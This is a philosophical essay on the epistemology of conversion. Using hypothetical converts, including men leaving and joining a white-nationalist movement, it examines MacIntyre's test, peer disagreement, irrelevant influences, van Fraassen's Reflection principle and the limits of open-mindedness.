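Alasdair MacIntyre suggested a way to tell when a change of view is an improvement in a 1977 essay, *Epistemological Crises, Dramatic Narrative and the Philosophy of Science*. He begins with everyday crises. For example, a man believes his colleagues value him highly until his employer suddenly fires him. The man remembers plenty of friendly remarks, but he no longer knows what they meant. He gets over the crisis when he finds an account that explains both why he held his old belief and how it misled him.

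MacIntyre uses the same standard to answer Kuhn. He argues that Galileo's physics was an improvement partly because it let people understand why earlier theories had run into trouble and why sensible people had believed them anyway. Someone who changes her mind on such grounds can point to a problem she already had and show that the new view explains it, so she has not made a blind leap. For MacIntyre, though, she can claim only that the new view is the best account anyone has given so far, and a later one may replace it.

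Moral views can also fail. A person may find that her principles conflict, that they rest on false beliefs about other people, or that she cannot live by them without doing things she thinks wrong. But it is harder to agree on whether a moral view has failed than on whether a prediction about planets has, and a convert may be tempted to call something a failure only because she no longer likes the view.

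### Leaving a racist movement and joining one

Suppose that Neil leaves a white-nationalist movement after ten years, and that Colin, who used to believe in racial equality, joins it.

The movement taught Neil that black people could never be good neighbours to him. Then he fell seriously ill. The Nigerian family next door drove him to hospital and looked after his children, while his comrades stopped calling. His old view had led him to expect the opposite, so it failed by a standard he already accepted. He now thinks he can infer almost nothing about a person's character from their race. This view explains what happened, and he can also explain why he held the old one. He knew hardly any black people, the movement's newsletter reported only the crimes they committed, and he joined soon after losing his job, when its members were the only people who sought his company.

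Malcolm X's change of mind at Mecca was similar. He could see by the standards he already held that the white pilgrims' kindness counted against his belief about white people. He could also explain why the belief had seemed true, because white Americans had given him a great deal of evidence for it.

Colin grew up thinking that people of all races would live together peacefully if everyone got a fair chance. Then the local factory closed, two young immigrants robbed him, and his friends called him prejudiced when he complained. The movement's members told him that different races can never share a country, and that teachers and journalists had hidden this from him. Colin now has an explanation for both the robbery and his former belief in equality. He thinks he has passed MacIntyre's test, and he feels as enlightened as Neil does.

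But his case is much weaker than Neil's, because it is not clear that his belief in equality failed. He believed that race gives nobody a lesser claim to fair treatment, which does not imply that immigrants never rob anyone. At most he has learned that he was too optimistic about how peacefully people would live together, and he can admit that without giving up the principle.

Colin also hasn't explained his old belief in a way that anyone could check. He takes newspaper reports of crimes by immigrants as proof that the movement is right, and the absence of such reports as proof of a cover-up. Neil's explanation could have turned out to be false, since he could have compared the newsletter with police records and found it accurate.

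Colin also has trouble accounting for what his old view got right. He worked for years beside immigrants who were honest with him, as he had expected, and now he has to treat each of them as an exception. Neil can keep what was true in his old view, such as the complaint that politicians had neglected his town, and reject only the claim that other races were to blame.

So the test separates Neil from Colin as long as the movement makes claims about how people behave. But suppose a cleverer recruiter drops these claims and tells Colin only that he owes his own race far more than he owes anyone else. A neighbour's kindness could not refute this. Colin might say that his belief in equality never explained the loyalty he feels to his own people, and that he had accepted it because comfortable teachers praised him for doing so. Neil might say that the movement never explained his gratitude to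 his neighbours, and that he had mistaken resentment for loyalty. Each man can then name something his old view failed to account for, explain why it once appealed to him, and say that the other only wanted friends.

There are still good arguments against Colin. People usually owe loyalty to their families because of the lives they have shared, and he has shared no such life with millions of white strangers. But this is an ordinary moral argument, and Colin will have to judge it on its merits. To apply MacIntyre's test, he must look for places where his outlook fails, but he needs moral judgement to recognise some of them, and his conversion may have changed that judgement.

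Ruth and Daniel are closer to this second version. Ruth says squeamishness misled her, while Daniel says he used to want revenge and mistake that for a concern with justice. Ruth can check part of her explanation. If squeamishness was behind her old view, she should have objected less to a painless execution than to a hanging. If she remembers opposing both equally, and old letters or friends confirm it, her explanation is probably wrong. But even if it is right, she has learned only that she opposed executions for a bad reason, and there may also have been a good one.

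Ruth also needs to apply the test to the view she really used to hold. She may remember it as cruder than it was, and a crude view's failure is easy to explain. Daniel now holds that view, so he could tell her whether anybody believes the version she has explained away.

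## How much should the possibility of conversion lower one's confidence?

The possibility of conversion should lower people's confidence considerably on questions where able people convert in both directions, but very little where hardly anyone converts. Philosophers dispute how much confidence should fall, because they disagree about whether someone with reason to doubt her own thinking may rely on it to answer the doubt. Anyone who applies MacIntyre's test to her own conversion faces this problem.

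### The pill and the restaurant bill

Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* gives an example of higher-order evidence, which is evidence about one's own reliability. He imagines taking part in a trial of a drug that makes people bad at algebra but leaves them feeling as clear-headed as ever. He has watched recordings of earlier sessions in which he heatedly defended answers that were plainly wrong. He then takes a pill that has a 50 per cent chance of being the drug, and solves a problem. He should be much less sure of his answer than usual, even if he can find no fault in his working.

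A stranger who solves the same problem can ignore Christensen's pill, because it affects only Christensen's thinking. Similarly, someone who reads Ruth's arguments for executions can judge them without asking how she came to accept them. Ruth does have to ask, because the answer may show that she is a poor judge of those arguments.

Disagreement can also be higher-order evidence. In Christensen's best-known example, he and a friend split a restaurant bill evenly, adding a 20 per cent tip and rounding up to the next dollar. They each work out the share in their heads, and in the past they have been right equally often. Suppose Christensen gets $43 and his friend gets $45. Most philosophers agree that Christensen should then think the two answers about equally likely, even if he calculated correctly.

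Christensen reaches this verdict by a principle called Independence. When two people disagree about a claim, each should judge how reliable the other's opinion is without relying on the reasoning behind their own. Otherwise Christensen could argue that because the answer is $43, his friend, who said $45, must have made a mistake. An amateur could dismiss a roomful of experts in the same way.

Christensen has to set his arithmetic aside rather than weigh it against his friend's answer. Given the bill, it is mathematically certain that each of them owes $43, and nothing about the friend can outweigh a certainty. If he let his arithmetic count in full, he would have to ignore both her answer and the fact that he sometimes makes mistakes.

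People who accept Independence usually favour conciliation, which means moving one's confidence towards the view of a peer who disagrees. The Equal Weight View, as Marušić and White set it out, is that peers who know each other's evidence should give both opinions equal weight. The opposing policy, steadfastness, lets a person keep her confidence because of the reasons she already has. Independence alone does not determine how far anyone should move, and Christensen admits that nobody has a general formula for this.

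### Disagreeing with a friend and with oneself

De Cruz points out that a conversion puts the convert in disagreement with both her friends and her former self. In De Cruz's example, the philosopher Catherine tells her fellow atheist Miguel at a conference that she now believes in God, then has to leave for the airport before she can explain why.

Miguel has learned that Catherine, who has his training and used to agree with him about the arguments, has changed her mind. This adds to what he already knew, which was that most people believe in God and that 73 per cent of academic philosophers do not. Catherine may have noticed something he missed, so De Cruz thinks he should at least write and ask her. This is sensible advice whatever one thinks of conciliation, because he will probably learn more from her reasons than from her conversion alone.

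Miguel might decide instead that Catherine has lost her judgement. If a friend insisted that two and two make five, he would doubt the friend, not the arithmetic. People often react this way to conversions, as when a sensible acquaintance becomes a Scientologist. De Cruz adds that conversion is what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience, one that gives people knowledge they could not have got otherwise and changes who they are. So Miguel can't easily tell whether Catherine now understands the question better than he does, worse, or about as well.

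Catherine has a similar difficulty with her former self. If she had converted purely by careful reasoning, she could trust her new belief more than her old one. But friendship and personal need help cause most conversions. De Cruz replies that these causes are generally no worse than the causes of people's original beliefs, such as their parents' religion. This is a fair defence of the new belief against the old one, but it does not show that either is well founded. If Catherine was an atheist because of her upbringing and is now a theist because of her friends, she has little reason so far to prefer one view to the other.

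De Cruz also thinks Catherine has evidence that Miguel lacks, because Catherine knows from experience that her religious beliefs can change profoundly. De Cruz concludes that Catherine should stay open to people who disagree with her, though DiPaolo worried that converts may do the opposite. Miguel knows that other people convert, but he can still suppose that he never would. Ruth could have supposed the same at thirty, but she no longer can.

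However, a belief that can change may still be reliable. Someone who corrects a mistake also learns that her beliefs can change, and she has no reason to regret the correction. To decide how much a conversion should worry her, Catherine needs to know how often conversions like hers end in error.

### Sixty one way and forty the other

Suppose a hundred able people convert on whether the state may execute murderers, 60 from no to yes and 40 from yes to no. At most 60 of them end up right, and whichever answer is correct, they reach it about as often as they would by tossing a coin.

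Ruth is one of the 60, but being in the majority is evidence for her view only if converts tend to move towards the truth, which is what she is trying to find out. If she sets aside her own arguments, as Independence requires, she has little reason to put her confidence far above 50 per cent.

Now suppose that 95 people move from no to yes and only 5 from yes to no. Either 95 of the converts are right or only 5 are, depending on which answer is correct. Converts who split almost evenly were unreliable on this question, but a lopsided split like this one means they were either very reliable or very unreliable.

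When people convert in only one direction, whether that is a sign of learning or of fashion depends largely on how many of them thought for themselves. If anyone who does so has a 60 per cent chance of moving towards the truth, one such convert should raise an undecided observer's confidence in the new view to 60 per cent. Five who convert separately, all in the same direction, should raise it to about 88 per cent. But if one person thinks the question through and 94 others copy her, the observer's confidence should stay at 60 per cent. Koestler's whole idea of the Soviet Union came from its propaganda, so a thousand admirers who had relied on the same propaganda would have provided hardly better evidence than he did.

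Learning is a better explanation when people with different friends and interests change their views in the same direction, especially if the new view disadvantages them, and when they can say what they learned. McAuliffe and McCullough (2019), in *Moral reasoning performance determines epistemic peerdom*, give the example of Benjamin Franklin, who at first resisted the case against slavery but changed his mind after considering the abolitionists' arguments and observing black communities for himself.

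The total number of converts in each direction can mislead if the two sides started out unequal. If 1,900 people initially opposed executions and only ten were in favour, then the 95 converts to yes are 5 per cent of the opponents, while the 5 converts to no are half of the supporters. Most converts moved to yes because almost everyone started at no, and the smaller group of converts may be more interesting. Conversions can also go mostly one way because people can't easily go back, as Arcesilaus joked about the Epicureans.

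### What is a feeling of insight worth?

Ruth might object that she is more than one convert among a hundred, because she remembers seeing the point. Suppose that 90 per cent of correct changes of mind come with a sense of clear insight, and 80 per cent of mistaken ones do too. If there are 100 changes of each kind, 170 people have the feeling, and 90 of them, or about 53 per cent, are right. So the feeling should raise the confidence of someone who started at 50 per cent by only about three points.

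If most converts feel that they have seen the truth, lacking that feeling is more informative than having it. Thirty of the 200 people lack it, and only ten of those are right, so a convert without it should lower their confidence from 50 per cent to about 33 per cent.

These percentages are invented, since there is no agreed set of correct moral answers from which to measure them. If only 30 per cent of mistaken changes felt like insight, the feeling would raise a convert's confidence from 50 to 75 per cent. In Christensen's drug trial, people feel equally clear with or without the drug, so the feeling gives them no evidence either way. Ruth cannot tell from the vividness of her insight which of these cases is closest to her own.

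### "You only believe that because..."

Ruth can learn more from the particular causes of her conversion. An irrelevant influence is something that causes a belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) begins with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates sentences true because of what their words mean from sentences true because of how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found this disturbing because studying at Oxford was no reason to accept the distinction.

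Nearly every belief has some irrelevant influence behind it, so people would have to give up almost everything they believe if all such influences were damaging. Vavova proposes that a person should revise a belief to the extent that she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it does not rely on the belief or on her arguments for it.

Vavova illustrates this with an imaginary experiment. Volunteers watch a short video and then read data about whether pets relieve the suffering of chronically ill elderly people. One volunteer finds the data compelling and buys her grandmother a puppy. Then the experimenters write to say that half of the volunteers saw a video with hidden cues that made them read the data in a particular way. The volunteer can't reply that the data really were compelling, because the cues would have made them seem so anyway.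 Someone might also have secretly influenced the experimenters, but they have no evidence of this, and on Vavova's test the mere possibility of error is not enough to stop them carrying on as before.

How much Cohen should doubt his view depends on what he knows about the two universities. One of them has misled its students, and if he thinks they teach philosophy equally well, it could as easily be his. But if he had evidence that Harvard students were more likely to be swayed by a charismatic teacher, he could reasonably keep his view.

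Ruth could ask the same about prosecutors and defence lawyers. Suppose she would now oppose executions if she had made friends with defence lawyers instead. She can still defend her conversion if prosecutors are better placed to understand what murderers deserve. Prosecutors meet the families of victims, but defence lawyers meet prisoners who grew up with violence, and sometimes ones who are innocent. Unless Ruth has another reason to think prosecutors see the question more clearly, she is in much the same position as Cohen.

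White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, had already argued that such cases are just cases of disagreement. As Vavova reports his view, Cohen should be troubled that intelligent people at Harvard reject what he accepts, but the story about his education gives him no further reason for doubt. Vavova answers that there can be reason for doubt even when nobody disagrees. If people learned that a dictator had brainwashed everyone in their country, they would have good reason to distrust their shared beliefs. Her answer is convincing, and it matters for morality because everyone in a society may accept the same injustice.

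In *Permission to Believe*, Schoenfield (2014) is more lenient about irrelevant influences. She defends permissivism, the view that the same evidence can make it rational for one person to believe a claim and for another to deny it. Palaeontologists, for example, have the same evidence but disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and she doubts that most of them are being irrational. They may weigh the evidence by different but reasonable standards.

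She then considers a woman who believes in God because she grew up in a religious community, and who would have become an atheist elsewhere. If both beliefs are rational responses to the evidence, her upbringing gives her no special reason for doubt. Schoenfield argues that the woman doesn't need an independent reason to think her belief is true as well as rational, because even a perfectly rational caveman who considered the arguments with no community to influence him would lack one. Once he set aside his own reasoning, he would have no grounds for expecting to reach the true answer rather than the other rational one.

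Permissivism helps Ruth less than it helps people who have always held their views. Schoenfield thinks that beliefs formed later in life are more suspect, because they may conflict with standards the person already had, while early beliefs have usually shaped everything else she thinks. Ruth formed hers after thirty. She would also have to accept that Daniel's opposition to executions is just as rational as her support for them. Schoenfield acknowledges this consequence, but a convert who thinks she has finally seen the truth may not want to accept it.

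Even if Ruth accepts it, she may wonder why her reasonable standards led to the truth when Daniel's did not. Schoenfield would say that Ruth can only judge this by her own standards, since nobody can justify their basic standards without using them. That is true, but it is more reassuring to someone who has only ever had one set of standards. If Ruth's standards changed when she converted, she has had two sets, and each seemed correct when she judged it by its own standards.

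*On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (Yarandi 2023) describes intermediate "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant influence on a belief is worrying but does not justify giving the belief up. The worry can still be a reason to investigate further. Given what she knows about her friendships, Ruth might reasonably go and listen to some defence lawyers.

### Are converts one's peers?

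A person could try to reject the argument by denying that converts are her peers. McAuliffe and McCullough argue that people who disagree about morality are often not equally good at moral reasoning. They cite evidence that children who scored higher on intelligence tests at age ten were more likely at thirty to reject racism and support equality between men and women at work, even after controlling for education. If only poor reasoners converted to a view, a good reasoner might be right to ignore them.

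Ruth should be careful with this evidence, because the more intelligent children also grew up to be more opposed to retributive justice, the idea behind her new view. That gives her at least a small independent reason to doubt herself. But McAuliffe and McCullough also report that more intelligent people are more prejudiced against corporations, Christians and the military. So intelligence may partly make people more likely to adopt opinions common among educated people, whether or not they are right.

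In any case, this objection does not apply to converts like Daniel, whose general ability Ruth has no reason to question. She may discount his opinion if he was drunk, had a financial interest in the answer or did not know the facts, but she can't discount it just because he converted to a view she thinks is wrong.

Christensen describes a case in which someone can fairly dismiss a peer's answer. He works out his share of the bill on paper, checks it several times with a calculator, and gets $43. His friend claims to have done the same but says the answer is $45. Two careful people almost never reach different answers by such a reliable method, so something strange must have happened. He can be surer of his own sobriety and sincerity than of hers, so he can reasonably suspect that she is joking or ill. He could have reasoned this way before seeing the bill, so his reasoning doesn't depend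 on the answer being $43.

Ruth also knows that she is sober and sincere. Knowing the same about himself reassures Christensen because repeated checking has already ruled out ordinary slips, leaving only strange explanations such as jokes and hallucinations. But Ruth can't use a calculator to check what murderers deserve, so she could still be making an ordinary mistake in moral reasoning without noticing, such as being too easily persuaded by people she likes.

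Deciding who counts as a peer is harder when people disagree about nearly everything. Christensen discusses an example by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and about many related moral, religious and factual questions. This leaves Ann with almost no neutral evidence of how reliable Beth is. Christensen replies that Ann may still know that Beth is honest, intelligent and familiar with the arguments. He thinks that the less the two sides have in common, the less reason each has to move toward the other's view.

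By this reasoning, the more completely Ruth's outlook has changed, the less her former self's opinion should count against her new one, because she has less in common with her former self. Oddly, a total conversion would then seem to give her less reason for doubt than a partial one. But her former self's opinion is only part of her evidence. She also knows that her whole moral outlook could change within five years, and the more complete the change, the more worrying that is.

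### The case for standing firm

The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects that conciliation gives too little weight to the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports 20 per cent confidence in a claim. One peer reads it correctly and is 20 per cent confident, while another misreads it and is 80 per cent confident. On the Equal Weight View, both should move to 50 per cent, as if they had reasoned equally well. If both had misread the evidence and arrived at 70 and 90 per cent, they would settle on 80, which Kelly thinks it would be absurd to call reasonable.

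Christensen agrees that it would be unreasonable. He replies that conciliation is the right response to one piece of evidence, the peer's disagreement, and can't be expected to correct every other mistake. The person who started at 80 per cent has reason to become less confident both because his peer disagrees and because he misread the evidence. The person who started at 20 responded properly to the original evidence and then to the disagreement, which happened to be misleading.

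Kelly is right that someone with excellent reasons is in a better position than someone with poor ones, even after they compromise. If Ruth's arguments for retribution are sound and Daniel's objections are not, an observer who understood the subject perfectly would tell her to keep her view. But Ruth and Daniel each believe they are the one who has judged the arguments correctly, so a policy of standing firm if one's reasoning was good will in practice encourage both to do so.

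The argument for steadfastness is stronger in moral cases than in the restaurant. Christensen and his friend can check their past answers with a calculator, so they have strong evidence that they are equally reliable. Ruth and Daniel have no such record for moral questions. Ruth knows that Daniel is intelligent and careful, but she has seen that such people can differ greatly in how well they judge moral questions. Christensen thinks that the weaker one's grounds for regarding someone as a peer, the less one should conciliate. So Ruth should probably move some way towards Daniel's view, but less far than Christensen should move towards his friend's answer of $45.

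### Would anyone still know that slavery is wrong?

Many able people once defended slavery. If disagreement from able people should make us less confident, it seems we might have to doubt that slavery was wrong, along with everything else worth believing about morality. Elga calls the general form of this worry "spinelessness". According to Vavova, White traces the danger to the demand for independent grounds for trusting one's own reasoning. He thinks nobody could fully meet this demand, so it must sometimes be legitimate to trust one's reasoning without such grounds.

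Christensen and Vavova both avoid the danger by putting the burden of proof on the doubt. Compare two rules:

- Lower your confidence unless you have independent reason to think you are more reliable than the person who disagrees.
- Lower your confidence only to the extent that you have independent reason to think the other person is as reliable as you are.

Christensen imagines meeting a man in a tinfoil hat who says that most people are deluded, and that he learned this from Elvis, whose face appeared in his waffle. The man rejects almost everything Christensen believes, so Christensen can't prove his own reliability without using beliefs that the man disputes. Under the first rule, he would need such proof to avoid doubting nearly everything. The second rule requires doubt only if he has independent reason to think the man is reliable, and he has none, so he can keep his beliefs. Vavova's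 test works in much the same way, since it requires doubt only when there is evidence of error, not whenever there is no guarantee against it.

Defenders of slavery were often much more impressive than the man in the hat, and some of them helped to write the American constitution. But as McAuliffe and McCullough point out, their arguments were self-interested and rested on falsehoods, such as that black people wanted others to rule them or lacked the capacity to reason. We can establish that these claims were false, and that slaveholders profited from them, without first assuming that slavery is wrong, so we have an independent reason to discount their opinion. Also, hardly any well-informed person today comes to believe that slavery is acceptable. The argument from conversion therefore gives us almost no reason to be less sure that slavery is wrong.

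An early abolitionist would have been in a more difficult position. McAuliffe and McCullough mention people who argued cogently against slavery long before any large movement opposed it, and they warn against judging a moral view by how many learned people accept it. Conciliation might have led such a person to doubt something true and important. She could have answered that her opponents were making money from slavery. But if some of them had been honest, careful and poor, then on Christensen's view she should have become less confident, just as he should become less confident that he owes $43 even when he does.

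This is a real drawback of conciliation, and the stakes may be high. But it is less serious than it looks, because she could have acted on her view without being certain of it. Being 70 per cent confident that slavery was a terrible crime would have given her ample reason to refuse to own slaves and to help people escape. Without conciliation, her honest opponents would also have had just as much right to ignore her.

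### Should one conciliate about conciliation?

Able philosophers disagree about conciliation, so anyone who believes in it seems required to become less confident in it. In an interview with the website 3:16 AM, Christensen says he is significantly less confident in conciliation than he would be if all excellent epistemologists endorsed it. He also suspects, a little guiltily, that he is still more confident than his own view allows.

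Conciliation can still be correct even if nobody is entitled to be sure that it is, but this uncertainty does make its effects milder. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that conciliation is right. If it is, her confidence in her view of executions should be 50 per cent, and if steadfastness is right, it may stay at 90. One rough way to allow for both possibilities is to add 60 per cent of 50 to 40 per cent of 90, which makes 66 per cent. Philosophers could disagree about that calculation as well. But to ignore Daniel completely, Ruth would need to be certain that steadfastness is right, and the disagreement among philosophers makes that certainty hard to justify.

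### Doubting the verdict and doubting the method

A change of mind can give someone reason to doubt what she now believes or how she forms beliefs. Barker, in *Disagreement and Deep Disagreement*, suggests that disagreement is evidence about the practices by which people came to hold their views. Christensen (2018) similarly thinks that a dissenting friend's reliability matters largely because it bears on the reliability of one's own thinking. But a person can have good reason to doubt what she believes without having much reason to doubt how she forms beliefs, or the other way round.

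Christensen becomes much less sure of his answer when his friend says $45, but hardly any less sure of his mental arithmetic, because he already knew he sometimes made mistakes. He would need to find many errors before he had reason to stop doing sums in his head.

Another of his examples shows how quickly repeated disagreement becomes strong evidence that a source is unreliable. Suppose that 99 per cent of almanacs are right about 98 per cent of facts, and the other 1 per cent are almost always wrong. If two almanacs disagree about one fact, the cause may well be an ordinary mistake. If they disagree about seventeen facts in a row, one of them is almost certainly worthless. Similarly, someone who has reversed one moral judgement has learned only a little about her method, but someone who has reversed a dozen unrelated ones has good reason to ask what is wrong with it.

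By contrast, Neil, who left the white-nationalist movement, has good grounds for his new view of race. But he joined the movement because he believed the people who befriended him after he lost his job, and he was wrong for ten years as a result. If he has since picked up his opinions about taxes from his kind neighbours in the same way, he should be less sure of those opinions than of his view of race.

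Ruth has some reason to doubt her verdict, because people as able as she is have moved in the opposite direction and she has no independent evidence that she judged the question better than they did. She also has some reason to doubt her method, because her moral judgement has been wrong at least once, as Koestler's had been. That error gives her some reason to re-examine other moral views she adopted from the same friends, but not to doubt her work as an actuary, because there she uses different methods and can compare her predictions with the claims that come in.

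## Should expecting to change one's mind affect what one believes or does now?

Expecting to change one's mind is a reason to change one's confidence now only if one expects to learn something that justifies the change. A person who expects friends, fatigue or a drug to change her mind has no such reason, though she may have a reason to protect herself from their influence. But people seldom know in advance why they will change their minds.

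At thirty, Ruth still opposed executions. Suppose she thought there was only a 10 per cent chance that some murderers deserve to die, and that before she moved, a friend showed her a survey of people like her who had taken jobs in the same city. Thirty per cent of them had come to support executions. She had heard no new argument, but she might reasonably have wondered whether to be less sure of her view.

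### Deferring to one's later self

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle for such cases, which he called Reflection. If a person supposes that she will later have confidence *x* in a claim *A*, then on that supposition her confidence in *A* should be *x* now:

*P(A | pₜ(A) = x) = x*

Here *P* stands for her present confidence and *pₜ* for her confidence at the later time *t*. If she does not know what she will think later, she should average the levels of confidence she might have, weighting each by its probability. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she will become 90 per cent confident that some murderers deserve to die, and a 70 per cent chance that she will stay at 10 per cent. The average is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, so under Reflection she should already be 34 per cent confident rather than 10 per cent.

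Van Fraassen (1995) defends the principle in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* by imagining a weather forecaster who announces a 50 per cent chance of rain on the evening news. The forecaster's own rules for revising forecasts overnight require him to put the chance below 20 per cent in the morning, whatever data come in. His evening forecast is too high, and he could have worked that out before he gave it.

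Van Fraassen had earlier relied on an argument about losing money. A boy thinks one block is worth three marbles, but knows that in a year he will think one marble is worth three blocks. He is willing to trade three marbles for a block today, and next year he will be willing to trade nine blocks to get the marbles back, which would leave him with the same marbles and eight fewer blocks. Someone whose present confidence doesn't fit the confidence she expects to have later can lose money on bets in the same way. By 1995 van Fraassen preferred the argument about the forecaster, because the argument about losing money depends on a theory of how people make decisions that may be oversimplified.

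The forecaster's mistake shows why Reflection is attractive. If a person expects the evidence, on balance, to raise her confidence, she already has a reason to raise it. Anyone who revises her confidence only in response to evidence, and by the standard rules of probability, will therefore satisfy Reflection. Ruth's confidence is 10 per cent, but she expects it to average 34 per cent later, so either she is neglecting something she already has reason to believe or she expects something other than evidence to change her confidence.

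### Drugs, forgetting and persuasive friends

Philosophers have found many cases in which it would be foolish to defer to one's later self. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, collects several of them:

- In an example by David Christensen, a drug called LSQ makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she is about to take it should not conclude that she can probably fly.
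- William Talbott imagines a person eating spaghetti who knows she will later forget this meal and remember only that she has spaghetti one night in ten. She should not be only 10 per cent confident that there is spaghetti in front of her.
- An agnostic is thinking of studying at a university where all the professors believe that people may choose their beliefs. She is 90 per cent sure that if she goes there she will come to believe in God, but her enrolment would be no evidence that God exists.

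Van Fraassen replies that none of these people has a reasonable opinion that violates Reflection. He imagines a scientist who has discovered that lacking a certain nutrient causes materialism, the view that everything is physical, and that her own diet will lack that nutrient for the next five years. In his view she should resolve to change her mind only for good reasons, and treat any new sympathy for materialism as a symptom, rather than simply predict that she will become a materialist. If the deficiency is so severe that she can't do this, what she says in five years will not really be her opinion, any more than what a hypnotist makes her say.

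This reply works for hypnosis, but not for the kind of influence that converts usually experience. Ruth's friendships would not have stopped her thinking, and her new view would have been her own opinion. She could have resolved at thirty to change her mind only for good reasons, but people are bad at recognising what has changed their minds, so the resolution would have been a poor guide to what she would do.

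It seems better to limit the principle. Briggs argues that a person must obey Reflection only if she is certain that she will receive true evidence and respond to it correctly, and should come close to obeying it if she is nearly certain. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) distinguishes deferring to someone's information from deferring to their judgement. If Ruth expects to forget something, she can ask what she would later think if reminded of it. If she expects to judge badly, like a man who knows that by midnight he will be drunk and sure he can drive, she should defer to her later self only partly or not at all.

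Ruth can apply this to the survey. Suppose she guesses that a third of the people who changed their minds had learned something and the rest wanted to fit in. She then has a 10 per cent chance of a change that deserves her trust. Otherwise, she will either keep her view or lose it for reasons unrelated to its truth. Her confidence should be 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, which is well below 34 per cent but nearly twice the 10 per cent she started with. If she thought everyone who changed their minds had wanted to fit in, her confidence should stay at 10 per cent.

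Another of Briggs's cases, which she adapts from Luc Bovens, comes closest to Ruth's. A scientist at a small-town university thinks she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She also knows that most small-town scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs says she should stand by her hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives, because expecting evidence is not the same as having it. This seems too generous, because if most discoveries like hers are mistaken, she already has some higher-order evidence that hers is too, even though she can't yet say what is wrong with it.

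### The dogmatism paradox

In the early 1970s the philosopher Saul Kripke raised a puzzle that seems to justify ignoring opposing arguments altogether. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Ruth knows that some claim is true, for example that slavery was wrong.
2. If the claim is true, any evidence against it is misleading.
3. So Ruth knows that any evidence she meets against it will be misleading.
4. People should disregard evidence that they know to be misleading.
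5. So Ruth should disregard all evidence against anything she knows.

Each step looks reasonable, but the conclusion would let a person ignore evidence against anything she knew. Gilbert Harman, who brought the puzzle to wide attention, answered that new evidence can destroy knowledge. A man who left his bicycle outside a library an hour ago may know that it is there. If he comes out and finds the rack empty, he no longer knows this, so he can't use it to dismiss the empty rack as misleading evidence.

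Harman's answer explains why people should not ignore evidence they already have, but not why they should look for more. While Ruth still knows that slavery was wrong, she could refuse to read anything that defends it, so that no clever argument makes her lose a true belief. Whether she should is a question about what to do. Schwenkler (2020) points out in *Risking Belief* that people can't choose their beliefs at will, but they do choose what to read, what to study and whom to talk to.

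### May one avoid being persuaded?

Schwenkler considers a secret agent who has to live among extremists and worries that their company will soften her opposition to them. He rejects always avoiding such risks, because that would prevent people from learning, and always taking them, because false views can look reasonable. Staying on guard is not enough either, because people become less careful, and those who stay on guard judge everything by the beliefs they are supposed to be testing. Avoiding only manipulative experiences is also difficult, because people disagree about which ones are manipulative, as when an atheist thinks a religious revival is manipulative and a convert thinks it showed her the truth.

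His own solution depends on the difference between knowing and merely believing. Compare two ways in which the secret agent might reason:

- All human beings deserve respect, so I should avoid spending a year with people who would persuade me otherwise.
- I believe that all human beings deserve respect, so I should avoid spending a year with people who would persuade me otherwise.

Schwenkler accepts the first piece of reasoning if she knows that human beings deserve respect, because then she is responding to a fact. He rejects the second because anyone could use it to protect any belief. Someone who believes something without knowing it should welcome ways of finding out whether it is true, such as philosophical argument, but has no such reason to spend time with a manipulative cult.

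A conspiracy theorist who shuts out the newspapers will think that he knows, and will reason in the first way. Schwenkler admits this. He set out to explain how avoiding persuasion could ever be rational, and does not claim to tell people when it is rational for them. That is a fair defence of his theory, but it doesn't help Ruth tell whether she should avoid persuasion. At thirty she would have said she knew that the state may never kill a prisoner, and Daniel would have said he knew the opposite.

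In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Fantl goes further. He counts a person as closed-minded towards an argument if she would not become less confident in her own view even after spending a long time on the argument, finding every step compelling and failing to find a flaw. Everyone is rightly closed-minded about a trick proof that 1 equals 0. Fantl thinks the same attitude can be right on controversial questions of ethics, politics and religion, because a person's failure to find a flaw is often weak evidence that there isn't one, especially if the argument uses methods she doesn't understand. Someone who knows no statistics should expect a good statistician to be able to baffle her whether or not the statistician is right.

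Fantl concludes that someone who knows an argument is misleading should not be willing to let it change her mind. Often she should not engage with it closed-mindedly either, because she would have to be insincere, disrespectful or ineffective. So she should often not engage with it at all.

Fantl is right about trick proofs, and probably about defences of slavery. But many people who follow his advice will think they know the answer when they don't. Suppose a hundred people feel certain about a moral question and ninety of them are right. If hearing the other side would correct five of the ten who are wrong, the group does better by listening if that would mislead only two of the ninety, but worse if it would mislead ten. If only fifty are right, and hearing the other side would correct half of those who are wrong, it would have to mislead more than twenty-five of the others to do harm overall.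 So the case for closing one's mind is weakest on questions like capital punishment, where capable people on both sides are certain. Fantl opens his book with a remark by Bertrand Russell, who accepted that open-mindedness has limits in theory but thought it almost always wise to recommend it in practice.

In *The Paradox of Empathy*, L. A. Paul (2021) raises a different worry, which does not depend on the person knowing that she is right. Paul starts from the idea that people who care about truth should be open to new evidence. To judge fairly what a very different person says about her life, one may have to imagine living it. But imagining it vividly could change how one weighs evidence, and by then it would be too late to decide whether the change was a good one.

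Paul adapts the story of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In her version, the song doesn't cause shipwrecks. People who have heard it say it revealed a deep truth, but everyone else thinks it ruined the listeners' minds. Ulysses can't find out who is right by imagining the song, because imagining it accurately would affect him as much as hearing it. For the same reason, an atheist may refuse to try seeing the world as a believer does, and a believer may refuse to try atheism. Paul finds that she has defended a kind of closed-mindedness, a result she dislikes.

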